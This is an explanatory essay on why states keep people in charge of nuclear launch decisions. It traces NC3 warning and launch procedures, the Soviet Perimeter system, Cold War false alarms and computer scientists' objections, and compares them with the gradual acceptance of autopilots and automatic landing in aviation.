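# Why people resist handing control of nuclear weapons to machines

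## What would it mean to hand nuclear weapons to a machine?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each of them, so far as outsiders can tell, a person decides whether to use them. Handing the weapons to a machine would mean letting software process the sensor data, classify it as an attack and send the order to fire without any person having to agree. The Soviet Union partly automated this process with Perimeter, a system for use if its leaders were already dead. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision, and the United States, Britain, France and China have all said publicly that people will continue to make that decision.

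Machines do much of the work around that decision. Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, for the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry the order to the forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the detail is secret, so the public account relies heavily on unclassified handbooks and what former officers are willing to describe.

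### From the first sensor to the launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a nuclear order could begin with either the military waking up the president or the president waking up the military. In the second case, no missile is in the air, and officers have time to ask why the president wants to strike. The pressure to automate comes almost entirely from the first case. The Congressional Research Service estimates in a brief on launch authority that a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that.

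Machines do nearly all missile detection. Satellites with infrared sensors register the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once and send the data to ground stations. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces this automation to the air-defence computers of the 1950s, which turned radar returns into tracks, and to early missile-warning radars whose signal processing picked out possible missiles from clutter that operators could not sort unaided. By the 1970s, software was separating missile plumes from background heat.

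A second kind of sensor then has to confirm the first. Under this rule, called dual phenomenology, a warning should draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Five radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand and misses one real attack in a hundred. If their faults are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But a real attack now goes unconfirmed if either sensor misses it, which happens about 2 per cent of the time instead of 1, and everyone has to wait for the radar. The calculation also fails if one fault can corrupt both streams of data. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, and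 such a tape supplies all the data that a real attack would produce.

People take over when the warning has to be assessed. Crews at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real, and officers weigh the sensor data against other intelligence and current world events. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning could be very high but almost never reached certainty. If the warning still seems real, increasingly senior people join a secure conference until somebody adds the president, which might happen within minutes of the launch in a sudden mass attack.

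The briefing that follows is partly conversation and partly the product of years of preparation. The head of Strategic Command would probably set out the strike options, which come from a "black book" that travels with the president in a briefcase called the football. Planners matched weapons to targets, and lawyers reviewed the results, long before anyone knew what the crisis would be. Staff could design a new option during the crisis, but only a small one.

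The president then decides, and needs nobody's agreement. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think he might have less than ten minutes to review the information and options and choose. He could fire before the enemy warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning, even if the radars haven't yet confirmed what the satellites reported. He could also wait. Missile submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the country could still retaliate, which is called a second-strike capability.

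To give an order, the president must prove his identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code does not itself unlock anything. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and can send it within a minute. Machines encrypt and carry the message, but the launch crews open safes and compare its codes with those on a sealed card.

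To launch land-based missiles, two-officer crews enter the number of the strike plan, computers assign the targets, and the officers turn their keys together. The missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people and about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

### Warning, advice and decision

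Public debate about AI in nuclear command often confuses three uses of software. The first is automated warning, where software determines whether missiles are flying and where they are going. The second is automated advice, where software sorts the evidence or recommends a response but a person formally chooses; engineers call such software a decision-support system. The third is automated decision, where the software's output launches the weapons.

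Automated warning is decades old, and the newer proposals are mostly for better ways to merge data from many sensors. The American military now wants automated advice. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would much rather promise the president options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also said that his command was developing AI-enabled tools of this kind. This seems slightly at odds with *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), in which Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command and control systems or its formal decision procedures. The two statements can both be true if the tools stay outside the formal system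 and inform the people inside it. Shanahan worries about exactly this arrangement, because leaders may not know that software in an intelligence network or a conventional sensor has shaped the information they receive.

A human can therefore make the final decision and still have little real control over it. Lin imagines a fully automated process that turns satellite data into a high-confidence recommendation for a leader. The leader still chooses, which meets the formal requirement of human control, but has no way to judge the recommendation except through the system that produced it. In Hays's table of risks, the highest category includes launches without human authorisation or veto, and also advice that people treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it.

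### The person beside the machine

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. A Minuteman missile, for example, stays in its silo until officers turn their keys. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor orders it to hold. A human is out of the loop when no person takes part once the system is switched on. A naval mine is an old example. Once a crew has laid and armed it, any ship that trips the fuse will set it off.

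People don't always distinguish between being in the loop and being on it. At the 2025 symposium that TWZ covered, Air Force and Space Force officers wanted people to stay in the loop or at least on it. The difference may not matter much for the supporting work of NC3, but it would matter enormously for a launch. A person on the loop of an automatic launcher would have a few minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, and the missiles would launch if that person were asleep, dead or unsure.

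A human presence is also only as good as the person's attention and judgement, which psychologists describe as failing in three ways. Automation complacency occurs when people monitor a machine less closely after it has proved reliable. A warning officer who has watched a display for years without a fault may check it less carefully than on the first day. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Shanahan expects this to be most dangerous in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as one's own judgement. An example would be a president who ignored a correct all-clear from software because an adviser had a bad feeling.

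### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. This is called the always/never problem, a phrase associated above all with Feaver. Officials call the first demand positive control and the second negative control. The Department of Defense lists both among the purposes of its command system, which is meant to allow authorised use "under all threats and scenarios" and to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised access.

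A measure that helps meet one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. The voting rule for land-based missiles is an example. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and launching them takes votes from two crews, so no single crew can start a war. But because two votes are enough, the missiles would still launch if the other three crews, six officers in all, refused.

An automatic launcher would greatly help ensure that nuclear weapons always work when they are needed. It would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the president and wrecked the command centres, and no officer could hesitate over the key. But removing people would also make it harder to ensure that the weapons never launch by mistake. If the sensor data were false, nobody in the chain could question it because they knew a training tape was running or found it odd that an enemy would attack when there was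 no crisis.

Automation can also help prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Permissive action links are electronic locks that keep most American warheads from arming without the right code. They help ensure that a weapon is "never" used without authorization, but they make it less certain that it will "always" work when ordered, because a crew that cannot get the code cannot use it. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process down and leave room for a last human check. Armed forces therefore accept automation even on the warhead if it can only prevent a launch, but they refuse a device that can start one. Better merging of sensor data might help meet both demands if it cut false alarms and gave the president more time. The two demands conflict most when the machine itself gives the launch order.

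A country can prepare for the president's death without handing control to a machine. The United States keeps an airborne command post in case the command centres on the ground are destroyed, and Hays writes that the flag officer aboard may then direct nuclear operations under classified rules. This delegates authority to another person, though it also carries a risk to the "never" requirement.

This literature rarely discusses chemical or biological weapons. International conventions ban both, and no state admits to keeping them ready for launch or bases its security on firing them within minutes of a warning. Without a demand that the weapons always be ready to fire, there is little reason to consider an automatic trigger. In arguments about machine control, "weapons of mass destruction" therefore means nuclear weapons in practice.

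At the symposium in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that a force which failed to consider AI was "going to lose", and he wanted it to process data and to find the safest route for a message from the president to the forces. On the same panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human being, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. A general distrust of machines cannot explain why the officers who run these weapons welcome AI but reserve this decision for a person. If the attack that the system is built for came, the president would know of it only through satellites, radars and the software that interprets them, and he would have a few minutes to choose from a menu that other people had drawn up years earlier. The same institutions have automated most of the steps that lead up to his choice, and much of what happens after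 it, but they insist on a person for the choice itself.

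## How close have states come to automating the launch?

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch. By the mid-1980s it had tested a system that could order its land-based missiles to fire after its leaders were dead, with only a few duty officers in a bunker between the sensors and the launch. The United States prepared for the same disaster mainly by giving launch authority to more people. No firm evidence shows that either government removed people from the process entirely, although former Soviet officials contradict one another about how automated the Soviet system was.

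### The fear of losing the leadership

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) contains interviews with retired Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials, most of whom Hines questioned in the early 1990s. Several of them recalled doubts that the Soviet Union, which had plenty of missiles, could get an order to them. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed a technical committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, compared the American and Soviet command systems for the General Staff. By his count, the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none. A single military cable joined Moscow to the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out American strike the Soviet Union could launch about 2 per cent of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent.

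The leaders were a weak point too. General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote strategy for the General Staff, told Hines about a 1972 exercise in which officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. They then gave him a real button and asked him to authorise retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leadership took part in no other nuclear exercise up to 1990. Officers who saw this had some reason to doubt that Brezhnev would decide well, or at all, with a few minutes' warning.

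According to Danilevich, the General Staff first built technical and organisational barriers against an unauthorised launch. It then looked for ways to guarantee that the missiles would fire when they should, and began sending orders over several channels at once, by telephone, radio and finally rocket.

American planners had the same fear and relied on officers. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that presidents had authorized military commanders to order retaliation if the commanders lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements, known as pre-delegation, existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people who could give the order.

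The difference probably depended largely on whom each government trusted. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines that in the early 1970s his colleagues had set out to secure absolute central control over nuclear weapons. A state with that aim will be reluctant to give distant generals the right to start a nuclear war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control of them, especially if it fears its own officers. Soviet commanders also worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. In Moscow, distrust of people was therefore a reason to remove them from the launch chain, a step people usually oppose on the grounds that machines can't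 be trusted.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers started with command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once in flight, each would broadcast the launch order to a particular group of ordinary missiles. Its silo could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that the ordinary silos could. The United States had similar rockets, but, as Hines told Danilevich, someone had to push a button to launch them.

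Perimeter connected the command missiles to a bunker and a set of sensors. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, became the best-known source on the finished system. West Hawaii Today (2012) described the system as "partially automatic". The public accounts agree on its general sequence.

Someone first has to switch the system on. In Blair's account, the General Staff does this in a crisis by sending a message to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, so the station can't launch anything until the message arrives. In an account that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced, the Soviet leader makes the decision after a warning of attack. Both accounts could be right if the leader makes the decision and the General Staff then sends the message.

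According to the same account, the duty officers in the bunker then wait with a checklist of three conditions: whether the switch is on, whether the bunker has lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and whether seismic and other sensors show that nuclear weapons have exploded. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* explains that the system stays dormant if the lines to the General Staff still work.

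If all three answers are yes, the officers can launch. Their order goes out through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles as far as 600 miles away. These take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour. The nuclear missiles below fire without any action by their own crews, so the officers in the bunker are the last people who could stop the attack.

The Soviets tested the arrangement on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles that took off 40 minutes apart but at first saw nothing unusual. In Blair's reconstruction, a simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. That rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan, and one of them, an SS-18, left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

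The accounts differ on how much freedom the duty officers had. In the version on Daily Kos, three or four of them sit in a concrete globe deep underground and are "empowered" to retaliate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commenting on a magazine article about Perimeter, described a single man with a launch button. Blair described only a small team who carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while automatic equipment did the rest. Moscow has never published the officers' orders. If they were free to refuse, there was a human in the loop, but if they were ordered to launch whenever the checklist was complete, they were closer to being part of the machine, though they might still have disobeyed.

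Perimeter also let a leader avoid deciding in a hurry. Without it, he might have only minutes after an uncertain warning to choose between firing and risking the loss of his whole arsenal. With the system on, he could wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if the attack was real. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), which draws on conversations with Yarynich, reports that its builders saw it as a way to restrain hotheads who might otherwise launch too early. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, since the system could reassure Soviet leaders even if the enemy had never heard of it and so wasn't deterred by it. However, this explanation comes largely from people who worked on the system, and they had every reason to present it as a force for restraint.

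### Did anyone build the fully automatic version?

The officials Hines interviewed called the fully automatic version the Dead Hand, a name journalists later used for Perimeter as a whole. Someone would still have had to activate the automatic version in a crisis, but after that it would have operated without any human involvement.

General Varfolomei Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that an automatic launch system existed. Korobushin had been first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces for ten years and was responsible for their control systems. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the command missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre were gone. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was switched off except in a crisis.

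Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, gave a fuller description six months later. In his version, the leadership releases a block at the centre, and control passes to automatic triggers beside each command missile, with no bunker or duty officers. Blair and Yarynich described a different design, and the witnesses may have been using one name for different machines.

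Two other men said that the automatic trigger never entered service. Viktor Surikov, deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, said he and his staff had designed it, including the seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told Hines that the system was in place. Danilevich told Hines that the General Staff had considered the idea and dropped it because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

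Each side has two witnesses, but Korobushin's and Kataev's accounts aren't independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev took part. Korobushin was also answering a question about an American directive on nuclear targeting, and Hines remembered him as angry, so he may have exaggerated how surely the Soviet Union would retaliate. Danilevich, for his part, was inconsistent. Earlier in the same interview, he had described a command missile that launched once seismic readings showed a massive strike, which sounds rather like the system he later said nobody had built. Another general told Hines that Danilevich knew more about strategy than Korobushin did, but whether engineers had installed a trigger is a technical question, and Korobushin ought to have known the answer.

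Hines concluded that the command missiles very probably entered service in the mid-to-late 1970s and that the automatic trigger reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. He couldn't establish that anyone had fully deployed it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), which published the Pentagon contractor's study that grew out of the same interviews, also left the question open. Surikov's story fits best with what Yarynich said later. Hines inferred that Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. The test that Blair described took place that November, and the system that came out of this period included officers.

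Danilevich's second reason for holding back was that the need had shrunk. The Soviet Union had built up a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that were hard to destroy, and its planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. This supports the main claim of Horowitz and colleagues, that states are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear for their second-strike capability. But it can't be the whole explanation. Kalashnikov told Hines in 1993 that improvements to central command had still done little to restore the country's ability to retaliate. If he was right, the General Staff refused full automation while the fear that had inspired it was still justified. It accepted a machine that could gather the evidence and transmit the order, but kept a few officers to decide whether to launch.

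Russia's Perimeter system apparently still exists. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in an interview translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy that the system was working and that Russia had improved it. He added that by the time it operated, few missiles would be left to launch. Some American writers now want an equivalent for the United States. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues for one.

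### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

While Soviet engineers were working on Perimeter, the warning systems on both sides gave false alarms. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet launch. The data came from a training tape loaded into the live computer. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded in about six minutes that the alarm was false.

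The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. In a passage reproduced by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later the secretary of defence, describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received several calls in the middle of the night from his military assistant, William Odom. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates blames the exercise tape, but the tape caused its alarm in mid-morning, Washington time. The night-time alarm came in June 1980, so Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the two.

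That alarm began at about half past two on the morning of 3 June 1980, when a display at SAC showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and seconds later many more. NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages down its lines, with a zero where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing erratically and the displays at different command posts didn't match. By then bomber crews had run to their aircraft and started the engines. The fault came back three days later, and crews started their engines again.

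*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes who could order what in response to a warning. Warnings moved up through a series of telephone conferences. The threat assessment conference could take "preliminary steps to enhance force survivability", such as sending up the airborne command posts. Only the highest, the missile attack conference, brought in the president, and nobody had ever convened it before 1980. Under a separate procedure, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) could apparently send crews to their bombers on his own judgement, without waiting for a conference, even if the data were ambiguous.

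The Americans also delegated a good deal, but only steps they could reverse. A single officer could order the bomber force to start its engines because he could also order them switched off. The harder a step was to reverse, the more people had to agree that the warning was real, and each of them had a chance to notice that something was odd.

Neither the tape nor the chip would have set off Perimeter, because the system was off in peacetime and a computer fault can't shake the ground or flood a sensor with radiation. A false report of missiles in flight would have had no effect on it, but a real nuclear explosion during a crisis, perhaps from an accident or a limited strike, might have registered as the destruction of the Soviet government if communications also broke down. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it would clearly rise in a crisis,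 the only time the system would be on.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the station south of Moscow that received data from the new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was false. He later said that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new system. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that the satellite's sensors registered as rocket flames.

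Petrov's job was to judge the warning and pass it to his superiors, and he could not launch anything. Hunt's review of *The Dead Hand* repeats the popular version, in which he had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack and probably saved tens of millions of lives. People disagree about what would have happened if he had reported the warning as real.

Danilevich's testimony suggests that others would probably have stopped it. He told Hines that the General Staff had thought it risky to fire on the first signal from its sensors, since even flocks of geese could cause false warnings, so it had created a procedure that involved several people. He also said that if the United States had used a single nuclear weapon, the leaders would have met to discuss what to do, whatever Soviet propaganda threatened. Five missiles might have led to a similar meeting. In 2006 Russia's mission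 to the United Nations said that no leader would have acted on one warning system alone, though a government has an obvious interest in saying so.

Other testimony in the same collection is less reassuring. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and he believed he had achieved it. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period", when his department kept someone on duty all night. Petrov was probably not the last barrier to a launch, but if he had confirmed the warning, frightened officials would have had only a few minutes to judge it, with a colleague's word that the attack was real. His doubts came from common sense about how wars start, which the satellite computer could not apply.

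### Objections from computer scientists

Some people who worked with computers thought machines already had too much control over the decision to launch. Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning. Johnson argued that a president who had to fire before enemy warheads landed would have no time to check the computers' warnings, so his approval would be a formality. In his view, the government had in effect handed machines a power over war that the Constitution gives to elected officials. Lin has a very similar worry about automated recommendations today.

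The federal courts dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Johnson v. Weinberger* in 1988. American judges tend to leave questions about military readiness to Congress and the president, and the courts never decided whether Johnson was right about the computers. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support him only in part. Officers questioned the machines quickly enough that the president never had to choose, but they were helped a great deal by how crude the errors were. A false attack that looked the same on every screen, and that the radars seemed to confirm, would have left a president in much the position Johnson described.

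Others in Johnson's profession shared his concern. In 1981 researchers in Palo Alto, many of them at Xerox, began what became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which warned against relying on computers in nuclear war. The group soon also opposed a larger project, the defence against ballistic missiles that President Reagan proposed in March 1983, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. The initiative's planners hoped to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, a phase that lasts only a few minutes and leaves too little time to consult a president.

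At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly hadn't. Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, since he would at least be on line all the time. Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked a real Soviet attack. Robert Cooper, who directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said the technology might make it impossible for the president to make such a mistake. Biden answered that Cooper had convinced him that Cooper shouldn't be running the programme. The weapon they were discussing was defensive and in most versions would destroy missiles, not cities, but the senators still objected, mostly to the president's absence rather than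 to the error rate.

In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel advising on the computing for missile defence. He had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to military research in general, but he resigned within weeks and sent the organisers a set of short essays explaining why nobody could ever trust such a program. Programmers would have to write it without knowing what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, and parts of the network would fail under attack. Programmers normally make large software dependable by using it and repairing the faults they find, but this program would run in earnest only once, in a war that would end before anyone could fix it. Simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because they test a program only against what its designers have thought of.

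The rest of the panel disagreed. In their December 1985 report, they accepted that one tightly coordinated program would be too fragile and recommended a looser network of battle stations that could each work largely alone, so that designers could test the parts separately and infer how the whole would behave. Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share data and divide up targets, which nobody could test under realistic conditions either. The proposed system would shoot at missiles in flight, and a mistake might waste an interceptor or destroy a satellite. The same objection about testing would apply to a program that launched nuclear weapons, where the first serious fault could kill millions of people.

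## How did pilots and passengers come to accept the autopilot?

Pilots and passengers accepted the autopilot one task at a time, over about a century, with a pilot always on board. Aviation is a natural comparison for nuclear command because it is an old and well-documented case of people learning to trust a machine with their lives. Engineers could try an autopilot in thousands of ordinary flights, with somebody ready to switch it off, so they did not face the testing problem that Parnas saw in missile defence.

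### Relief for tired pilots

Pilots of early aeroplanes had to keep their hands on the controls all the time. In 1912 the Sperry company, an American maker of gyroscopes, built a device to take over some of that work. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it, so the device could sense the tilt and move the control surfaces to correct it. Lawrence Sperry, the founder's son, demonstrated it at an aviation safety contest in Paris in 1914. He flew past the crowd with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out on a wing, and the aircraft stayed level.

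The demonstration created little demand. Flights were short, the apparatus was heavy, and military pilots wanted aircraft they could maneuver sharply. Many airmen also took pride in making the constant small corrections that flying required.

Longer flights persuaded pilots and passengers to accept the autopilot. By 1930 a more compact Sperry autopilot had held a US Army aircraft on its heading and altitude for three hours. In 1931 Wiley Post flew round the world with a navigator, Harold Gatty. Two years later he did it alone with a Sperry autopilot and beat the earlier time by 21 hours, although the autopilot broke down more than once and he had to land for repairs.

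Airlines began fitting autopilots in the same decade. The autopilot took over the most tedious part of the job and left take-off, landing and decisions about the weather to the pilot. If it malfunctioned, the pilot could disengage it or overpower it by pulling harder on the controls. Crews nicknamed it George. International rules now generally require an autopilot in airliners with more than twenty seats.

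A machine's ability to do a task has been a poor guide to when people would let it. In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the take-off and landing. The first automatic touchdown with passengers aboard came 18 years later, and pilots still taxi and take off manually on most airliners.

### How automatic landing won approval

Fog gave airlines a commercial reason to automate the landing. British European Airways lost flights to it every winter, and British government engineers had been working on blind landing since 1945. In their system, the autopilot followed two radio beams from the airfield, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. A radio altimeter then measured the aircraft's height over the last few feet so that the autopilot could raise the nose before the wheels touched.

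The off switch that had reassured pilots in the 1930s was little use during an automatic landing in fog. A pilot who distrusted the autopilot at cruising height had plenty of time to take over, but a few feet above the runway he had only a second or two and could not see the ground. Many American specialists therefore wanted to give the pilot better instruments and have him land the plane. The British engineers concluded that the autopilot had to be safe without his help.

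With human pilots, roughly one landing in a million ended in a fatal accident. The Air Registration Board, then Britain's aircraft certification body, asked for automatic landing to be about ten times safer, causing no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

No single autopilot of the time could meet this standard, so manufacturers installed several in parallel, called redundant channels. If one channel failed during the final half-minute of one landing in 100,000, that would be a hundred times too often. With two channels, a comparator can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty one, so it disconnects both and leaves the aircraft steady for the pilot to take over or climb away. This is called fail-passive. With three, the two that agree override the third and finish the landing, which is called fail-operational. The three-channel system is lost only if two channels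 fail in the same landing. With three possible pairs, the chance is 3 × (1/100,000)², or about three landings in ten billion.

As with the two kinds of missile-warning sensor, the calculation is valid only if the faults are independent. A fault in a shared power supply or an error in the radio beam could cause errors in all three channels at once. Manufacturers separated the power supplies, and airports installed monitors and standby transmitters for the beams. Later, when software replaced analogue circuits, some makers had different teams write the programs for parallel computers, expecting that the teams would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

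An airline would need about 30 million landings without a fatal accident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in ten million, so engineers could not prove safety by counting crashes. Instead, they listed the ways each part could fail, estimated how often each failure would happen from the part's record, and calculated the chances of failures occurring together. To show that a system without faults would land in the right place, they simulated large numbers of landings with varying winds, aircraft weights and beam errors, and made enough real landings to check that the simulation was accurate. For the lowest-visibility landings, the chance of touching down outside a prescribed area of runway must be no more than one in a million.

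A British European Airways Trident arriving at Heathrow from Paris made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers on 10 June 1965. Crews then used the equipment in clear weather, when they could see what it was doing, and regulators lowered the visibility limits in steps that remain in the rules today. In Category I, the pilot must see the runway by 200 feet and can land by hand. In Category II, the limit falls to 100 feet. In Category IIIb, the aircraft can land in as little as 75 metres of visibility, and the pilot doesn't have to see anything before touchdown. Crews also agree beforehand on an alert height. If one of the autopilot's channels fails above that height, they abandon the approach, and if one fails below it, they let the remaining channels land the aircraft. A further category covers landing with no visibility at all, but airlines don't use it because the pilots would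 be unable to find their way to the terminal.

### Computers and the flight engineer

In the 1950s a long-haul cockpit held five people: a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator (Forbes BiH, *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, 2026). Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, was much harder to remove.

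American unions first fought each other over the flight engineer's seat in the cockpit. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot in it, while the flight engineers' union wanted to keep it for its own members. The engineers went on strike in February 1961 and grounded much of the country's airline traffic. Twenty years later, manufacturers proposed to remove the seat. The Boeing 767 automatically monitored the systems that the engineer had watched, and its flight-management computer calculated the route, speed and fuel use and directed the autopilot. ALPA threatened a national stoppage. By then junior pilots filled the third seat at many airlines, so the union was defending its members' jobs as well as a margin of safety.

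President Reagan appointed a task force, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings. In July 1981 the task force reported that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely without a third crew member. Boeing converted the 767s it had already begun building with a flight engineer's station to two-pilot cockpits. The dispute ended because both sides accepted the task force's findings, and perhaps also because two pilots were already flying smaller jets safely every day.

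The Airbus A320 brought fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers instead of moving the control surfaces directly, and the computers normally prevent the pilot from banking too steeply or flying too slowly. This raised a different objection, that a pilot might need to exceed those limits in an emergency. Boeing responded on its 777 by letting pilots override the limits with more force. Pilots accepted both designs, though many still argue about which maker was right, so they evidently didn't insist on final control over every movement of the aircraft.

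*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a human correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. Kahn takes this as evidence that a person's hand on the controls is not always a safeguard. She is right about the catapult, where the correct movement is known in advance and crews have repeated the launch many thousands of times.

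### Automatic rescue in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a system that takes control without the pilot's permission. Three-quarters of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Usually the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a hard turn, and an alarm does little to help an unconscious pilot.

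According to Doby (2014) in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a collision is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull it up.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that kept pulling them away from it would be useless and possibly fatal in combat. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres that exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapon attacks or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions, which was the purpose of the project. The designers would therefore let some crashes happen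 if preventing them would make the system a nuisance. The software waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and pilots can override it.

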